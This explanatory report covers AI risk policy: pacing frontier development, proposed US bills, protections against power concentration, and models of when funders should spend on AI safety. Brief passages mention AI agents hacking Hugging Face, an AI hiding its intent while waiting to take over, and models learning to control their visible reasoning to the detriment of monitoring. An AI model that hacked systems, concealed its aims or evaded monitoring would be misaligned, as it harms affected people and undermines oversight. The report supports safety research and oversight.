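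Respirators also stay useful because they filter out almost any airborne germ, including ones nobody has designed yet, though they do little against a disease that spreads through food or insect bites. If robots were soon building factories, as Cotra thinks possible, later stockpiles would be cheap. That is a reason not to buy 30 years' supply now, but the country would still need enough to last until the robots arrive.

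Early detection makes every other response easier. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner will have infected a sixteenth as many people. Health agencies already test sewage for known viruses. To catch an unknown one, they would have to read the genetic material in many samples and look for anything spreading unusually fast. AI could do much of that analysis, but people would still have to reach agreements with sewage works and airports, install equipment and collect samples every week. Detection also achieves little if there are no respirators to hand out, so the two measures are worth much more together.

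Many companies that make DNA already check what their customers order, but an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't. A law that covers every seller could do much more good than persuading one more company to screen voluntarily. Such a law could take years, though the screening software may be quick to improve. Screening will also protect people less as laboratories buy machines that make DNA on site, unless the makers of those machines build the checks in.

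Software repair is the misuse defence that AI helps with most, but defenders need to start early on replacing old equipment that no longer receives fixes and on rehearsing how a hospital or power station would run without its computers. Both would be useful whatever model an attacker had.

### Rules that apply to every generation of AI

A government could require developers to pass a demanding test before AI crosses some dangerous level of capability. If the danger comes back with each generation of AI, a one-time test does little. Suppose that each of ten generations has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a careful review halves that chance. Reviewing only the first generation lowers the total risk from 18.3% to 17.5%, while reviewing all ten lowers it to 9.6%. Reviewing every generation requires an institution with staff, money and authority that last as long as companies keep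 building stronger AI.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, makes a similar case for what he calls "building the brakes". He thinks restraint should apply again at each new level of AI, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next one. He considers it a mistake to picture a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes. People would also have to keep weighing the downsides of delay, especially if unapproved projects were catching up.

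Delay has real harms, because people die and other disasters can happen while the world waits. Carlsmith uses a yearly risk of about 0.75% for an individual's death and 0.1% for an existential catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, he estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve this easily for at least a few years. He rejects demands for near-certainty that AI is safe, because a delay that no longer makes AI safer still leaves people exposed to these other risks. Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, generally favours at most a few years of delay.

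Carlsmith also disputes the idea that rivals will always race. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, compared with 60% if its competitor builds it first. If both hold back, the chance is 10%. A country that expects its competitor to race has a reason to race too, but one that expects its competitor to hold back would add 40 percentage points to the risk by racing. So a believable promise to hold back could change what both do. The example assumes that both governments believe the danger is real, and a leader who doesn't would race anyway.

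Companies and outside researchers have begun to propose specific ways to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November plan, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to pace development. Amodei still thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

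The speed limit is a period in which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build stronger ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 and may lengthen it. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, each built with help from the last. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 14-day wait 26. The 14-day wait would prevent an intelligence explosion that took days, but it would hardly slow one that took a year. The company could also keep using its older models during the wait.

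Anthropic has made a larger change to its own schedule by delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei says the company will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is closer to a standing institution than to a one-time test. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance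 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other training methods make use of intelligence a model has already gained by learning to predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate on shared measures and published his company's scores. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it as the yardstick would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

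Some evidence supports each objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that general ability among open-weight models with the same perplexity has risen about half as fast as among the best open-weight models. If that also holds for closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model doesn't need to use the letter Z, so a company might be able to worsen its score without losing much ability. They still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways to slow down.

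A cap could make monitoring easier or harder. It would help keep AI's reasoning visible, because models that predict text better tend to do more reasoning without writing it down. But it would also give companies more reason to use reinforcement learning, which can help models control what they write.

Limiting how companies use their computing power would be harder to get around. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose this use, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that research on making AI more capable be limited to a fixed share. In their example, an AI company starts out using 64% of its computing power for that research and 4% for other research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so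 they want governments to use it to build something more durable.

### Protecting people's influence

Wider ownership of capital could protect people against losing their wages and against a few owners gaining all the economic power. Alaska has had a version of this since 1982, when it began paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that legislators could decide the amount each year. This supports Davidson's preference for giving people investments of their own, because a state can cut the dividend it pays from a state fund.

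The United States has also tried giving people investments directly,

 with $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If an account grew by 6% a year for 18 years, it would hold about $2,850. Spending 4% of that each year would provide $114, far too little to replace a wage. AI might make the shares grow much faster, but that would also benefit people who already owned more of them. A government could act faster by giving everyone a large stake in AI companies, though existing owners would resist. Workers have more power to overcome that resistance while employers still need them.

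Limits on AI in armies and government also have to come early. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That wouldn't stop either government from replacing most of its soldiers with AI. A rule requiring several institutions to approve any change to military AI would go further. Later AI systems could help draft that rule and look for loopholes, but they couldn't supply the human soldiers needed to enforce it.

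Giving more people access to strong AI would make it harder for one group to use a lead against everyone else. Project Glasswing gave such access to a few organisations that wanted to secure their software. Evaluators inside AI companies would provide knowledge of what those companies can do. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. Guaranteeing courts and legislatures AI as good as the executive's is more ambitious and remains a proposal. The guarantee would have to cover each new model, since six-month-old AI could be far behind during an intelligence explosion.

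Measurement takes few resources to start, but it is very hard to do later. Future AI may be much better at analysing whether people can still overrule institutions, but it can't go back and test how well officials worked without AI in 2026. The search of Claude conversations was a start, but longer studies and tests with planted errors would show more.

### What current bills and agreements cover

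*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. By contrast, the first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

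The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses AI improving AI. Officials could limit how fast capabilities grew or how much companies put into developing new models, and could require human oversight of the work.

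These bills mainly cover misuse of new models and loss of control over them. Blocking a release can keep dangerous weights from becoming public, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded. The SAFE AI Act fits repeated alignment problems best, because its limits could apply to every generation of models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills would broaden ownership, restrict how far a government automates its army, or measure people's influence over institutions.

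Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although it would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as slow. The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

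Laws in one country also leave out developers elsewhere. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A commitment to human oversight could help against gradual disempowerment if it applied to ministries and companies as well as AI laboratories. It would help much less if it only required someone to approve decisions they couldn't understand or reverse.

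The Compact is still a proposal. A narrower agreement on incidents might come sooner, since OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for common reporting, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. Shared reports would help people learn from failures in each generation, but they would do little to spread power.

### When one protection increases another risk

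Tight control of AI can keep it away from terrorists while leaving it in the hands of a few companies or officials. Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow or stop AI development, but worries that many forms of international restraint would centralise development and concentrate power. The danger is greatest if the public loses access while those in control keep building. For example, the MONITOR Act's approval rule covers release, so a company might still use a stronger model internally. Requiring tests before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce that gap.

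Who sets the pace of AI development also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to trusting him with so much power when Anthropic is leading the race. If companies froze their capabilities at today's levels, the leader would keep its advantage. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent concentrated power, but its plan depends on rivals agreeing to limits. Public rules and independent auditors could make such an agreement less like a cartel.

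A slowdown doesn't have to keep AI from the public. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power companies use to improve AI but generally exempt what they use to serve customers, partly because outside access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Customers could still misuse those models, so companies would need safeguards.

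Slowing AI development can also prolong the danger from misuse. Suppose that existing models carry a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, that safe, stronger AI would end that risk, and that all catastrophes count equally. Each extra year of delay would then have to cut the risk from stronger AI by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith notes that rising biological risk is an argument for pausing earlier, if people are going to pause at all. Respirators, pathogen detection and software repair would make waiting less dangerous without restricting who can use AI.

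Sharing strong AI with courts, legislatures and auditors raises the risk of theft, because each copy of the weights is another target. If ten institutions each had an independent 1% annual chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10% a year. The institutions could instead use the model through a few secure data centres, but whoever ran those centres could then cut them off. A law could require the operators to keep serving every approved institution unless a court agreed to a suspension, with a separate emergency power that expired after a few days.

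## Spending on safety now or saving for crunch time

Projects that take years to build have to start early, but funders still have to decide when to spend the rest of their money. Money they don't spend this year can earn a return and may buy something better later. How much to hold back depends partly on whether risk is concentrated in crunch time. It also depends on what money will buy by then and how much late work relies on early work.

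### Reasons to wait

The simplest reason to wait is that investments grow. The economist Philip Trammell studies "patient philanthropy", which means investing money for a long time before giving it away. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* gives an example in which $1,000 earning 5% a year grows to more than $125,000 in a century. Trammell (2020) concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

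The presence of other donors strengthens this argument. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders pay for everything early on and the patient ones take over later. If impatient donors already pay for today's work, a patient donor can do more good by saving money for when theirs runs out.

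A century of growth is little help to someone preparing for crunch time, though. Over five years, a 5% return adds only 28%, and a modest fall in the usefulness of money would cancel that out, so the case for saving needs much higher returns. In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discuss why a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously might plausibly expect to multiply their money by 10 to 100. They think markets haven't priced in what AI could do. They also argue that philanthropists don't have to spend their money before human-level AI arrives, and make a case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it.

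People who wait will also know more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord described early work as suffering from "nearsightedness": the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to reduce it. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

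Finally, AI may make safety research much cheaper. If its cost halved every year, money held for three years would buy eight times as much research, even without investment returns.

### Reasons to spend early

Ord's essay also gives reasons to work early. If people are heading in the wrong direction, it helps to find out sooner. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come early. An hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later, although recruitment slows once the easiest people to persuade have joined. Some research also has to be done in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough.

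In 2014, Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and recruitment, and leaving more of the research on specific risks to later decades. At the time, surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. The decade Ord was planning for is over and many forecasts now give earlier dates, so his reasoning supports a larger share of direct research than it did in 2014.

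Influence can also become more expensive. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence over AI development in 2022 as in 2015, because more groups were competing for influence. They expected the figure to eventually fall to 2%.

The start of crunch time is also uncertain. If it has a 15% chance of starting in any given year, a five-year training programme that starts today has a 44% chance of finishing before crunch time begins. If the programme starts two years from now, the chance falls to 32%.

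But crunch time might also be far away. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that people should plan a portfolio of work that allows for this uncertainty. In one scenario in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, AI research is fully automated only by the end of 2045. People working on safety would then have had about twenty more years to gather resources and improve their strategy, but even then they might lack good ways to spend what they had saved if the field was crowded or the leading developers had moved to China.

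### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer tried to weigh these considerations mathematically. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how other people develop AI, through personal connections or laws.

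Both are stocks, which spending builds up and time wears away. Write M for money, R for research and I for influence, with x and y for the amounts spent each year on research and influence. With the default values, the yearly changes are

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I,

where r is the rate at which unspent money grows and c is the amount of influence that spending buys, which falls as competition increases. The small exponents on x and y represent diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces new research only 1.23 times as fast, and doubling the influence budget produces new influence only 1.15 times as fast. Influence also fades quickly, losing half its value in less than three years if nobody renews it.

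Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, S. The chance that human-level AI goes well if it arrives at that point is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the level of preparation that gives an even chance of success, and k sets how steeply the chance rises around that level. This produces an S-shaped curve. The first preparations barely help, those in the middle help a great deal, and the last ones add little. The funder chooses the spending schedule with the highest average chance of success across all the dates when AI might arrive, with a 2% annual discount for other disasters that could make the work useless.

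Because the curve is S-shaped, the best spending rate depends on how much money the funder has. A rich funder should spend fast, because it can buy enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve quickly. A poorer one would get little from spending right away and may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. The table gives the approximate best yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money.

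| How hard it is to make AI go well | AI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table. The best schedule raised the average chance of success by about 2% to 39% compared with spending a constant 4% a year. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%.

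A later simulation, designed to find one spending rate that would work well across a wide range of assumptions, led to a more modest recommendation. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% afterwards.

All these percentages date from 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed that funders had about $4 billion for AI safety, based on a larger pool of effective altruist wealth. More than half of that pool was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of the paper's publication. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model's general finding, that funders who expect AI soon and have enough money to make a difference should usually spend faster, is more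 useful than the percentages.

### The fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a clear sign that human-level AI will arrive after a short, known interval. In their model, a funder who spends 10% of the remaining money during a six-month warning raises the measure of success by 36%, and one who spends 20% during a one-year warning raises it by 56%.

Cook and Corlouer found that a fire alarm raised early spending, even though the funder could save and wait for it. One likely reason is that their default settings make late work more productive when earlier work is in place. Under those settings, doubling the research done before the alarm increases new research after it by 23%.

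In an online discussion of the model, an economist pointed out that the fire-alarm calculation depends on the units the funder counts money in. The default settings give research an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to make late spending less productive. If the funder counts in millions of dollars, $10 million is entered as 10, and late spending is 56% as productive as early spending (10^0.05 divided by 10^0.3). In thousands, the same sum is entered as 10,000, and late spending is only 10% as productive. In billions, it is entered as 0.01, and late spending becomes more than three times as productive as early spending.

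Cook replied that this error doesn't affect the main results, because they assume no spending after an alarm. But it does affect the fire-alarm results. A note on the later simulation also includes a guess that removing the alarm would raise the best spending rate, which is the opposite of the original finding. So the claim that a fire alarm favours early spending needs support from outside this model.

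The model also leaves out most safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, and it assumes that spending can't delay AI. It treats the arrival of human-level AI as a single test that the world either passes or fails. Money left over after that test has no value in the model, so a funder can't use the model to decide how much to save for dangers that continue afterward.

### Early work that makes later work more useful

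A simpler example shows why it matters how early and late work combine. A funder has a budget of 100, and crunch time is five years away. Whatever they save grows by 8% a year, so saving all of it would give them 147 by then.

If the benefits of early and late work simply add up, the funder should put everything into whichever gives more benefit. If a unit of spending does equal good at either time, saving everything gives 147 units of benefit and spending everything now gives 100. If early work were 1.6 times as useful, spending everything now would give 160 units and be the better choice.

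Now suppose early work multiplies the value of late work. For example, researchers might develop ways to check AI's alignment research before funders pay AI to do a lot of it. The late research might be worthless without those methods because nobody could trust it, and the methods would have nothing to check if that research were never done.

| Spent early | Available at crunch time | Benefit if the work adds | Benefit if it multiplies |
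|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147 | 147 | 0 |
| 25 | 110.25 | 135.25 | 2,756 |
| 50 | 73.5 | 123.5 | 3,675 |
| 75 | 36.75 | 111.75 | 2,756 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the funder spends e early, the product is 1.47 × e × (100 − e), which is highest when e is 50. The return on investment doesn't affect the best split, because a higher return multiplies the benefit of every split by the same factor. Even if savings grew tenfold, the funder should still spend half now, so high returns alone don't justify saving nearly everything.

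An even split isn't always best. If people have already done the equivalent of 40 units of early work, the best amount to add is 30. If late work matters more, the funder should save more. For example, counting late work twice in the product (early × late × late) moves the best split to one third early and two thirds late.

The benefits of respirators bought at different times mostly add up, while trained researchers and trusted testing methods tend to multiply what later money can achieve. Real safety work includes both kinds of spending, and the second kind deserves early money even from someone who is confident that most of the risk lies in crunch time.

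### A reserve for the risks that remain

If the hazard rate stays high after crunch time, the funder shouldn't spend everything during it either. Take the funder who spent 50 early and now has 73.5. Crunch time carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and so do the decades after it. Every 25 units the funder spends on one period halves the risk in that period but doesn't change the risk in the other.

Spending all 73.5 during crunch time cuts the first risk to 2.6% but leaves the second at 20%, so the chance of getting through both is 78%. If the funder keeps half in reserve, each risk falls to about 7%, and the chance of getting through both rises to 86%.

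If the danger ended with crunch time, the reserve would lower the chance of survival from 97% to 93%. But keeping half is better than keeping nothing if the chance of continued danger is above about 36%, and a small reserve is worth having if that chance is above about 13%.

Cash held in reserve could lose its value during the transition, or its owners could lose control of it. Funders could instead endow institutions that monitor AI, or pay during crunch time for protections that last. In this example, protections that reduced both risks would be better than a reserve that reduced only one.

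### Paying for AI labour

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people to do research, policy analysis and advocacy. In a few years, AI might do this work better than most of those people, and the money should then mostly pay for access to AI models or rented chips.

During crunch time, an AI company could use its chips to train a stronger model, so it might charge funders a very high price to use them. Cotra suggests that funders hedge by holding assets that rise in value along with computing power. A funder could buy shares in chipmakers or other AI companies. It could also buy chips, rent them out in ordinary times and use them for safety work during crunch time, although it would still need a deal to run the latest models on them.

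If a $1 billion fund is all in cash when the price of computing triples, it can buy a third as much computing as before. If 40% of the fund is hedged in assets that also triple, it grows to $1.8 billion and can buy 60% as much. But the hedge also ties the funder's wealth to the companies whose risks the funder wants to reduce, which could make it harder to support rules that would lower their profits.

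A hedge won't help a funder buy AI labour if the leading company keeps its best models for internal use. Cotra expects the start of crunch time to be fairly commercial, with the leading companies perhaps within a month of each other and investors wanting revenue. She is much less certain about what happens later. Funders should therefore be ready to buy when crunch time begins rather than at its peak, and could try to negotiate access in advance.

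Funders also have to be able to spend quickly. Cotra said grant proposals at Open Philanthropy passed through two to four layers of approval, which wouldn't suit a sudden billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. Wiblin suggested that a funder might hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra recommended building up gradually. She said funders and the groups they support should keep testing which of their tasks AI can do, track spending on AI separately, and check whether its share of their spending is rising fast enough. They might also shift towards fields where AI is especially strong, such as mathematics.

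### Whether early safety work displaces later effort

Early spending could also reduce others' efforts later. AI companies have commercial reasons to prevent some failures, since a harmful product can lead to lawsuits and new regulation. If a donor pays for work that a company would soon have done anyway, the company can spend the money it saves on making AI more capable.

The same thing could happen through warning signs. A visible failure alarms companies, voters and governments, who then put more effort into safety. That makes failures rarer, and people may relax again. Early safety work that prevents the failure also prevents the alarm. In July 2026, for example, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).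 Better safeguards at OpenAI might have prevented the hack, but companies would have had one less reason to improve their security.

If donors add 10 units of safety effort, and the resulting calm leads companies and governments to do 8 units less, the net gain is only 2. Preventing a warning incident that would have led to a strong and lasting law could even leave the world less safe.

This argument applies mainly to fixes for today's products. It gives no reason to delay research on much stronger AI, work on verifying treaties, or tests that reveal faults to the public. One version recommends developing AI control methods now but not using them until AI is capable of taking over. That seems too risky, because nobody knows exactly when AI will reach that point, and failures in the meantime could hurt people. An AI waiting for a chance to take over might also give no warning. Researchers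 can raise the alarm more safely by producing failures in controlled tests and publishing the results.

### How fast funders are spending in 2026

The largest funder has chosen to speed up its spending. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. It has also simplified approval, so a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the lead investigator.

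Coefficient Giving explains the change partly by the growing chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money they receive today more valuable than money they receive in two years. Its co-founder Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving tries to "move faster to spend down our resources".

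The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $550 million from the main funders in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though many are best guesses and some money is counted twice. Far more could follow if the Anthropic and OpenAI stock market listings create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, an estimate that Smith reports. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to almost $40 billion, and a twentieth of that would exceed the bulletin's total for 2026. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of them to charity.

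This prospect is central to the disagreement with MacAskill. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30% to 50%. It argues that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI, since many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. If AI shares rise sharply, other people who want to fund safety will therefore get richer along with the donor who saved.

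For example, a donor's savings might grow tenfold while the total money for AI safety grows thirtyfold. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total, each dollar saved will do a third as much good as a dollar spent today. MacAskill's case is stronger if enormous sums can be spent on AI labour without making an extra dollar much less useful.

In the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that saved money will have much less impact, because by the time it is spent people will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. This argument is persuasive if one short period settles everything, but less so if survival still leaves open how power is shared or which values last, two of MacAskill's main concerns.

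Some smaller donors have already chosen to give now. *Donating 80% while it still counts* describes a couple who had given away half their income since 2014 and drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025. *We need unhobbled donors* urges others who can move quickly to support neglected projects before the new wealth arrives, which it predicts will happen slowly and unevenly.

In the multiplying example, spending only 5% early would make sense if late work counted 19 times as heavily as early work, which seems hard to defend for the field as a whole. A single donor could still be right to spend that little early. If others already fund enough early work, a donor who saves everything may bring the overall split closer to the best one, as in Trammell's model. People with new AI fortunes may be well suited to saving, because much of their money can't arrive early anyway. Some of that money could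 be reserved for after crunch time, if its owners commit it before they know who has come out ahead.
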